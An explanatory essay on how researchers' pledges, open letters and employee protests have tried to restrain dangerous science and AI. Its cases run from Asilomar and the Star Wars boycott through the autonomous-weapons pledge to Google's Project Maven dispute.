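# Researcher pledges, open letters and employee protests as means of restraining AI

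## What pledges, open letters and employee protests are meant to do

Pledges, open letters and employee protests are the main ways researchers and engineers have tried to restrain work in artificial intelligence (AI) that they consider dangerous or wrong. Most of the people who use them hold no seat in government or on a company board, but they can withhold their labour and use their standing as experts to support a public statement. Since 2015, AI researchers have promised not to help build weapons that select human targets on their own, Google employees have petitioned against a Pentagon project called Maven, signers of a 2023 letter have asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and others have resigned.

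Scientists used these methods well before modern AI. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called off some of their own experiments and asked colleagues worldwide to do the same. In the mid-1980s thousands of American physicists refused money for a missile-defence programme. Historians have had time to study what followed in both cases.

### Who is bound, who is addressed, and what signing costs

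A pledge is a public promise that the signers make about their own conduct, such as never to build a given weapon. It binds only them, and they give up whatever they would have earned or learned from the work they refuse. An open letter is a signed public text in which the signers ask a company, a government or a whole profession to act. Signing it binds nobody, and the signers usually give up little. Employee protest is collective pressure by staff on their own employer, through petitions, walkouts, refusals of work or resignations. Those who take part can lose their jobs.

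The fight over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics called "Star Wars", produced examples of each. In May 1985, in what was effectively an open letter, more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to abandon such systems (Los Angeles Times, *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'*, 1985). Within weeks physicists at Cornell University were circulating a pledge to take no SDI money. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories wrote to Congress instead. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* explains that laboratory staff had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. One engineer, Ruquist, described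 in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job* (1988) leaving an SDI contractor in February 1987 to criticise the programme freely.

The same promise could therefore end a laboratory engineer's career without affecting an astronomy professor's. This matters because recipients have to judge how strongly the signers feel. An act that shows conviction because it requires a sacrifice is called a costly signal, and a signature that requires no sacrifice is a weak signal.

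### Raising an employer's costs

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how members respond when they think their organisation is going wrong. In a 1970 book, he named two responses: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means objecting from inside. Managers take objections more seriously when they expect resignations to follow, but people who leave can no longer object from inside, and they are often the ones who cared most. Loyalty makes people stay and keep objecting for longer. Ruquist's case reversed the usual order, since he had to leave before he could object publicly.

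Luders (2012), in the closing chapter of a book on the American civil rights movement, argued that whether a target gives in depends on two costs the movement imposes on it. *Vacillators or Resisters*, by Turner and De Fazio, describes disruption costs as the losses the movement causes during the dispute, and concession costs as the losses the target expects from giving in. A target will concede if disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resist if the reverse is true. If both are high, it will waver between token concessions, negotiation and repression, and if both are low, it will follow local custom. King (2011) gives a reason to expect disruption to work especially well on companies, which is that a few senior managers make the decisions, so protesters have fewer people to influence than they would in a state.

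For an employer the comparison can take the form of a simple inequality. Management yields when

n × q × r + h + b > v

where n is the number of employees who object, q is the share of them whom managers expect to leave over the decision, r is the cost of replacing each one, h is the added cost of hiring when candidates stay away, b is the damage to reputation, and v is the value of the disputed work. That value includes any later contracts the work may bring, and also the price of teaching staff that protest succeeds.

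Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 employees sign a petition against a contract worth $30 million in profit. Each departure would cost the company $400,000, and keeping the contract would also do $6 million in damage to hiring and reputation. If managers expect 2% of the signers to leave, keeping the contract costs $14 million, so they keep it. If they expect 8% to leave, the cost is $38 million and they drop it. The break-even point is 60 departures. If the contract would lead to others and is really worth $300 million, the break-even point rises to 735 departures, nearly three quarters of the signers, and the petition fails even if managers expect 8% to leave.

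Everyone can see the number of signatures, but q is a guess, and the two sides mostly compete to influence that guess. A few resignations, or a team that refuses an assignment, can change it more than another thousand names. Managers can also reduce the left-hand side without conceding anything, by moving objectors to other projects, raising pay, recruiting people who do not mind the work, or dismissing organisers so that fewer colleagues dare to follow.

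The inequality also assumes that the people in charge calculate what they stand to lose. Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme on Northern Ireland in 1968 and found that one minister, William Craig, did not fit it. Under the scheme, Craig should have wavered because he was under pressure from both civil rights marchers and loyalists. He resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post for it. Craig was one politician in a divided society, but an executive who sincerely believes in a military contract or fears a technology may also act differently from what the calculation would predict.

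A larger gap is that the inequality covers only one firm's accounts. Substitution happens when another firm or worker takes over the work that the first one gives up. If a company abandons a contract and rivals pick up 90% of it, the protesters have fully succeeded at their own workplace but reduced the total work by only a tenth. A rival may even hire the people who left. Substitution is seldom perfect, since a replacement can be slower, more expensive or worse. One firm's refusal is serious if only two or three firms can do the job, but if fifty can, it may have little effect beyond the consciences of those who refused.

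### Legitimacy, recruitment and common knowledge

The organisers of the SDI pledge knew that the Pentagon could find other scientists. Much of their case, in wording reproduced by the American Physical Society, was that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to the programme and "give legitimacy" to it while its backers were seeking support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today in 1985 that every application for funds would convey an implicit scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers came with it. On this view, refusal has value even if someone else does the research, because the signers withhold their approval. This works only if people such as legislators or voters care what the signers think and can act on it.

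The effect on recruitment is slower. If a field or a company acquires a bad name among students, fewer of the best will enter it, and some people already inside will leave. Money works against this effect. *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, published in Optics & Photonics News, reprints a September 1986 Optics News item that reported physicists' worry that SDI was drawing scientists out of more promising civilian research. A bad name may also leave the field less cautious as well as smaller, because the people who stay away are those with the most doubts.

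The last channel is common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Many scientists may privately doubt a programme while each assumes that the rest approve. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), signed by laboratory scientists, said that officials had given an "erroneous impression" of nearly unanimous support for SDI among scientists and engineers. A public list of names corrects that impression for everyone at once, which private conversations cannot do.

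Common knowledge can also let rivals stop together. Suppose two laboratories would each rather pause than race, provided the other pauses too. Neither will pause first, because it would lose the discovery without preventing anything. If both publicly sign a pledge, each has reason to expect the other to pause, and the pause can last without enforcement. This fails if one laboratory would rather continue while its rival waits. Knowing that the rival will pause then gives it an opportunity to cheat, and the two need someone with power over both, such as a funder or a government. A statement with enough signers may help here too, by showing officials that a rule would have support among the people it restricts.

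### Tests of success

Success can mean several things, so it helps to ask the same four questions of every case: whether the addressee did what the signers demanded, whether it would have done so anyway for commercial or political reasons, whether the change lasted, and whether others took up the work. The second question is usually the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun events without the protest. The best available evidence is timing, what decision-makers said privately, and what comparable firms or laboratories did without such pressure.

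### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz gave up the project and later left for England to do other work, partly from unease about genetic engineering. Berg eventually held back too, but others in the field went ahead. By October 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had copied frog DNA inside bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. They chose frog genes because these seemed less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the work only after it was done.

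By 1973, recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources, was easy enough to make that scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, and on 26 July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which was both a pledge and an open letter. The signers deferred two types of experiment and asked scientists throughout the world to join them. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before starting a wider class of experiments, those that insert animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes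 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to consider setting up an advisory committee on hazards and guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay, and might end, some worthwhile research.

Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for an AI safety institute that wanted to know how closely the episode resembled its own problem. About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules. Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter, voted against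 the organisers' document.

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and exit showers, and a level of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Because the NIH paid for most of the work, it could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Legislators proposed federal, state and local controls. The National Library of Medicine records that none became law, though Grace notes that Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily imposed a local ban.

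On the first test, the letter did about as well as any document of its kind could. The signers got the pause, the committee, the meeting and the guidelines. The events of 1971 to 1973 suggest that the pause would not have happened without the letter. Other laboratories had moved ahead when Berg's held back alone, but all of them stopped after the signers asked publicly with the Academy's support, although nobody enforced the request. We would expect this if common knowledge was part of the cause. The demand was also easy to accept. It was temporary and narrow, partly because the committee wanted colleagues to agree to it. The field was small, and the signers included Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the key methods. Many scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

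The pause lasted about seven months, as intended. The guidelines lasted longer, but the NIH began relaxing them in late 1978, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Experience had shown the dangers to be small, so this was hardly a defeat. But because the dangers were small, nobody knows whether the precautions would have held against a real hazard. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, and doubts that the participants would have closed down a large part of their own science on a suspicion.

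The record on substitution is more mixed, because companies were entering the field while the scientists deliberated. According to Yi, Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared with his name on it, and the university applied for a patent that November, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. After finding this out, they kept working with the clones and destroyed them only later.

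Yi sees this as a sign that commercial competition overwhelmed the safety regime. Grace was more positive, concluding that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily and more rigorously than most universities did. The breach occurred in a university laboratory, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Genentech, which won the race to produce human insulin, avoided the restrictions on natural human genes by building an artificial one. The guidelines changed how Genentech made insulin but did not stop the race.

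Historians disagree more sharply about what kind of success Asilomar was. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves. Berg believed that the openness of the process had earned public trust. Hurlbut disputes this in *Taking responsibility* (2025), arguing in a passage that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces that such self-regulation wins acquiescence and protects scientists' autonomy for a while, then breeds distrust. The critics have a good deal of evidence that the meeting was selective. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda, and they did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and treats the celebrated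 version of the meeting as a myth. The pause still happened, but these criticisms bear on whether the scientists restrained the technology or mainly kept the decision about it for themselves.

### The pledge against Star Wars

The SDI pledge had far more signers but much less influence on events. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright began circulating it at Cornell in mid-June 1985, and physicists at the University of Illinois joined the drive. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw support. By October, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in Princeton's physics department had signed, according to the newspaper report *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. In May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the country's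 top 20 physics departments. Promoters of a British version told Physics Today that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached had signed (*Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*).

James Ionson, chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office, told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact whatsoever, because most signers worked in fields the programme did not need (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, 1986). A spokesman said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals from universities in the first months of 1986 and could afford to fund a tenth of them. Officials had good reason to play down the pledge, but if those figures are roughly right, nine in ten applicants could have withdrawn before any money went unspent, though the programme might have had to settle for weaker proposals. Gronlund conceded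 at the time that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

The budget supports the same conclusion. Robert Krinsky reported in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue from Science for the People, that SDI funding to universities, in constant 1982 dollars, was $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987. It therefore grew more than fivefold during the pledge's first full year. The boycott may have slowed that growth or contributed to the 1987 drop, but the figures alone are not enough to establish either.

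In 1974 the people who controlled the techniques signed, and the main funder took up their requests. In 1986 the signatories' opponent was the funder itself, which could choose among the thousands of researchers who had not signed.

Signing carried some risk. The Pentagon controlled most federal research money, and Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, had told senators that he was not particularly interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research. But a physicist with no prospect of an SDI grant gave up little by refusing one, and Ionson's dismissal was based on that point.

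The organisers had aimed above all at legitimacy, and the evidence on that is harder to interpret. Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. That is a campaigner's judgement, and it does not separate the pledge's effect from that of the technical criticism around it. Polls that Physics Today collected in 1986 suggest that wider public opinion had barely changed. The share of Americans who thought such a system could work was 62% in January 1985, before the pledge, and 58% that November.

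In a telephone survey, 549 randomly chosen physicists thought SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, which confirmed that doubts about it were widespread. But they also favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%, which was awkward for the organisers because the signers were refusing to do that kind of work. Supporters of SDI meanwhile formed their own committee, with about 90 scientists.

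Some who shared the organisers' doubts disliked their method. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, had deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. A later study, *Discursive Choices*, treats the boycott as a social movement that challenged how universities did military research while its members still presented themselves as scientists in good standing with existing institutions. The pledge left professors' jobs, departments and other grants alone, which helps explain both why they could sign in large numbers and why the SDI office could carry on without them.

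## The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. Between 2015 and 2018, AI researchers opposed such weapons with two open letters, a boycott of one university and a pledge. They wanted governments to agree on a ban, but in November 2026 governments were still arguing about whether to negotiate one.

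### The letters of 2015 and 2017

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), appeared on 28 July at the opening of a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. In it, more than 1,000 AI researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the text and helped verify the signatures. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, was one of the organisers. The physicist Stephen Hawking and others outside the field also endorsed the letter, which eventually gathered 34,378 signatures.

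The signers expected these weapons to be feasible within years. They granted that using machines could spare a side's own soldiers, but feared that this would make governments readier to fight. Most of their argument was about how cheap the weapons would be. Nuclear weapons need materials that are expensive or hard to get, but an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description does not. Once one major power built such weapons, others would copy them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. The signers also worried that a public backlash against their field could hold back useful AI.

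On this argument, researchers could not solve the problem just by refusing the work. If a single major power can start an arms race, preventing one requires every major power to hold back, and only an agreement between states could achieve that. The signers therefore asked for a ban and made no promises about their own conduct.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI firms in 26 countries sent a second letter, addressed to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The signers included Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They said they felt especially responsible because others might turn their companies' technology into weapons.

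The founders' demand was vaguer than the publicity suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and did not use the word "ban". A press release from Walsh's university, *Killer robots* (2017), described the letter as a call for a ban, and Fortune (2017) pointed out the difference. A founder could therefore sign without endorsing a ban, though most newspaper readers would have assumed that the signatories supported one.

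The founders addressed their letter to a group of government experts that was due to meet for the first time on 21 August, the day after the letter's release. The UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions.

### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times (2018) reported that the partners would develop AI for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. Walsh and his colleagues privately asked the university for assurances and did not get them. On 4 April, 56 researchers in 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, announced a boycott.

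*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduced their letter. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, receive visitors from it or contribute to any project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

The private requests had begun more than a month earlier, but KAIST answered the public letter within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, wrote to the signers that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

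KAIST gave no assurances for a month, then replied within hours once the boycott was public, which is good evidence that publicity mattered. Luders's two costs help explain why KAIST conceded so quickly. It ranked 95th in the world that year, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), and it stood to lose contact with some of the best-known people in AI. To end the boycott, it only had to renounce something it said it had never planned. The threat was also credible, because the signers personally controlled everything they were withholding. None of them worked at a South Korean institution, so they had little to fear from KAIST or its partners.

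The boycott's effect inside the centre is less clear. During the boycott, KAIST said it would continue both its cooperation with Hanwha and its defence research, as Park reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (2018). Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects. Park found that its four main projects were an AI command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, an aviation training system and an object-tracking technique. None of these is a weapon that selects people, but a drone that can navigate and track objects would become one if it were given a warhead and permission to fire. The boycotting researchers had to rely on the president's word about where the work would stop.

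KAIST continued its military research in the following years. In 2023 another Hanwha company opened a centre at the university to develop autonomous driving for unmanned military vehicles, including ways to navigate when an enemy jams radio signals (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). KAIST also began developing very small military drones with the defence ministry (the same newspaper's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*). Neither project, as the newspaper describes it, involves a machine choosing whom to attack, so KAIST may well have kept its promise. The boycott secured a narrow commitment that left the university free to work on most of the technology an autonomous weapon would need.

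### What the signers promised in 2018

Three months later the campaigners asked researchers and companies to commit themselves by signing a pledge. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, announced it on 18 July 2018 at that year's meeting of the same AI conference in Stockholm. By then 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed, as Conn reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

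The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) called on governments to adopt strong norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because such rules did not yet exist, the signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures, about 15% of the number on the 2015 letter. Publicity may account for part of the gap, since the letter came first and had famous endorsers. But people are probably also more willing to ask for a ban than to make a promise about their own work.

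The boycott had put pressure on a single institution, which could end the boycott by making a specific statement. The pledge instead left several thousand signers to judge their own conduct. It did not provide for monitoring, and a signer who broke it risked only embarrassment.

It was also hard to tell what would count as breaking the pledge. The physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative had promised not to take money from a particular programme, which could be checked in grant records. Whether someone has broken the weapons pledge depends on how a machine behaves in combat and who decided to kill. According to Conn, the organisers meant weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to authorise lethal force. They excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

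If a machine proposes targets and an operator has five seconds to approve each one, the operator formally makes the final decision but may in practice approve everything. An engineer who improves object-tracking software may not know which weapons it will be used in, and could sign the pledge in good faith while helping to build a lethal autonomous weapon.

Official definitions do not settle which weapons the pledge covers. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That definition would include a system that shoots down incoming missiles on its own, which the pledge's organisers left out. The 2015 letter used a third definition, "offensive" weapons beyond meaningful human control. Most signers probably had a similar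 machine in mind, something like the armed quadcopter in the first letter, and that general understanding is enough for a moral statement but not for deciding a disputed case.

### Musk, Google and the drone-swarm contest

One such case began in January 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced a $100 million prize contest for software to direct groups of unmanned vehicles. The software would turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" (the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*). In mid-February, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. Musk, who controls both companies, had signed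 the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge.

Whether he broke his promise depends on how the software would work. If an officer names a target and the swarm finds its own way there, a person has decided to attack. But if the officer orders the swarm to clear an area and the drones pick out the people in it, no person has chosen whom to kill. The same software might do both jobs, and the buyer could change the settings after delivery.

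Musk signed as an individual, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla appears on the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations. This hardly releases him from the pledge, since on any ordinary reading a chief executive whose company develops a weapon is participating in its development. But SpaceX itself promised nothing, and its engineers are bound only if they signed for themselves. No committee rules on whether Musk has kept his word, but the entry into the contest shows that his signature did not keep his companies away from work close to what he had renounced.

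Google entered the same contest but acted more cautiously. Google DeepMind had signed the pledge as an organisation, and its founders Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg had signed individually. Google as a whole did not sign, but Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, did. On 11 February 2026, after its proposal had been selected to advance, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records indicating that an internal ethics review had preceded the decision.

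This is the best sign that a promise of this kind still had some influence eight years later, but it is weak. Google had dropped the ban on weapons from its published AI Principles in 2025, so that rule no longer required it to withdraw. The reviewers may have been thinking of DeepMind's pledge, staff opinion or the company's reputation. Google had also applied in the first place. So had Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018 and was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use at the time (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026)).

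Google's exit did not end the contest, since SpaceX and xAI were still competing five days later. The Pentagon did lose a strong entrant.

### The appeal to governments

All four actions were meant to support a treaty, which the campaigners hoped to achieve mainly through the CCW. Its members had begun discussing autonomous weapons by 2013, before any of the letters. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, was already pressing for a ban.

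In December 2016, 123 states agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions. Walsh said in the 2017 press release that the first letter had "helped push this issue up the agenda" and helped to start those talks. The timing fits his claim, since the decision came some 17 months after the letter. But diplomats and campaign groups were already working on the issue before the scientists got involved, and they could have secured the talks without them. The letter probably made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction, since people who built AI systems were saying that the weapons were close, but no one knows how much time this saved.

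More governments came to favour a ban over the next two years. The campaigners counted 19 in August 2017, 26 after a meeting in April 2018 and 30 on the list that accompanies the pledge. The 30 include China, Brazil and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, Britain, France or Israel. The pledge cannot explain the growth in the spring of 2018, which came before it, but the boycott and the earlier letters might have contributed.

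The main obstacle was the CCW treaty's consensus procedure, which in practice lets any one member block a decision. According to Conn's article on the boycott, Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will complained in 2017 that the vast majority of states were ready to act and a minority was stopping them.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution can pass by majority vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. The resolutions kept the subject on the agenda and showed how few states opposed them, but they could not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

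At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign's count of sympathetic governments had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes these more loosely as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 30 that had endorsed a ban in 2018.

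*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the week. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the account is detailed and its outline agrees with JURIST's. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters then gave up one element after another, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Under the text at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

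The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

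Thöni has a point, because an expert group told to draft a text is further along than one that only discusses the subject. But the group still works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026. More than eleven years after the first letter, its central demand had still not been met.

Scientists deserve less credit for the progress that occurred than the prominence of their letters suggests. Diplomats, including those from the seven-state bloc, did the bargaining, and campaign groups supplied much of the language. For instance, Article 36, a British disarmament group, had been promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013, before it appeared in the 2015 letter, the KAIST boycott and the 2026 Red Cross statement. Researchers contributed technical authority and press attention, especially between 2015 and 2018.

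The two groups later became hard to separate. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, six governments, the Red Cross and others co-sponsored a forum in New York. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin that November.

### Whether the pledge created a norm

Defenders of the pledge can argue that it helps establish a norm, whether or not it stopped any particular weapon. A norm is a shared expectation about what decent people in a field will do, and it can change behaviour before any law exists. The pledge was meant to stigmatise an arms race in these weapons, much as scientists had helped to stigmatise biological and chemical weapons.

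Some evidence supports them. KAIST evidently found the accusation damaging. Besides denying it, the university removed news of the centre's opening from its website and began describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm", Park reported. It would have had little reason to make those changes if it felt no stigma. Google's ethics review, whatever its grounds, suggests that at least one large company still treated autonomous drones as a special category in 2026.

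Even the Pentagon's contest announcement describes the software as carrying out a commander's intent. That wording could reflect the norm, but officers have always wanted weapons they can control, which could explain it just as well. KAIST's embarrassment came three months before the pledge existed, so the stigma must have had other sources, including the campaign groups and the two letters. The pledge may have strengthened an attitude already common among AI researchers, but it probably did not create it.

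Critics' best argument against the pledge is its list of signatories. The organisations that signed are mostly universities, learned societies, small technology firms and advocacy groups, along with the Sisters of St. Francis and the French Transhumanist Association. No large arms manufacturer signed. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, may have given up real business, since it could plausibly have sold to armies that wanted autonomous weapons. Most of the others were unlikely to be offered the work they promised not to do. Star Wars officials had made the same objection to the physicists' boycott in 1986, and it is stronger here because arms companies could hire from a much larger pool of programmers.

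Walsh said in 2018 that the arms race he had warned of had begun, with prototypes under development in the United States, China, Russia and Britain. By November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, was saying that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI in the targeting cycle. The signers failed in their aim of preventing the race, though it might have gone faster without their campaign.

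More signatures of the same kind would probably not have changed this, because weapons programmes did not depend on the signers. In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees, whose company already held a Pentagon contract, had more leverage.

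## Google employees and Project Maven

Google's contract was for Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had started in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Maven's software searched the footage for vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, and it could track people as they travelled to and from different places, Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State. The algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But analysts used the labels to narrow down potential targets, so a labelling mistake could affect a decision about whom to attack.

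Google described its part as modest. A spokesperson said it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images, and that the use was "non-offensive". If Google had supplied nothing else, the Pentagon could have kept using the free software after the company left. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline that suggests closer involvement. Google's engineers were working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. A team had visited a drone base to meet the analysts who would test it, and the company was considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

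In a leaked email from September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that the deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. She expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. Her wording, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could refer to Google's future revenue, as The Intercept interpreted it, or to the Pentagon's spending on all of Maven. The programme had cost about $70 million in 2017.

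Google's sales team was mainly interested in the work that might follow Maven. Black called the project "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. Black was apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black described as "priceless".

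Google did the work as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, under a contract that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the military use of AI would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to leak and wanted to release it on Google's own terms, but the company announced nothing. Many employees first learned of the project from an internal mailing list in late February 2018. Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in early March.

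### The protest from March to June 2018

The employees who objected wanted different things. Kate Conger, who covered the story for Gizmodo, told PBS News Hour that some wanted Google to do no military work, while others feared that a computer would one day decide whether to carry out a drone strike. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

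Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, tried to reassure employees. She said that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons, and that the contract was "only" for $9 million, which was $6 million less than the sales team's figure.

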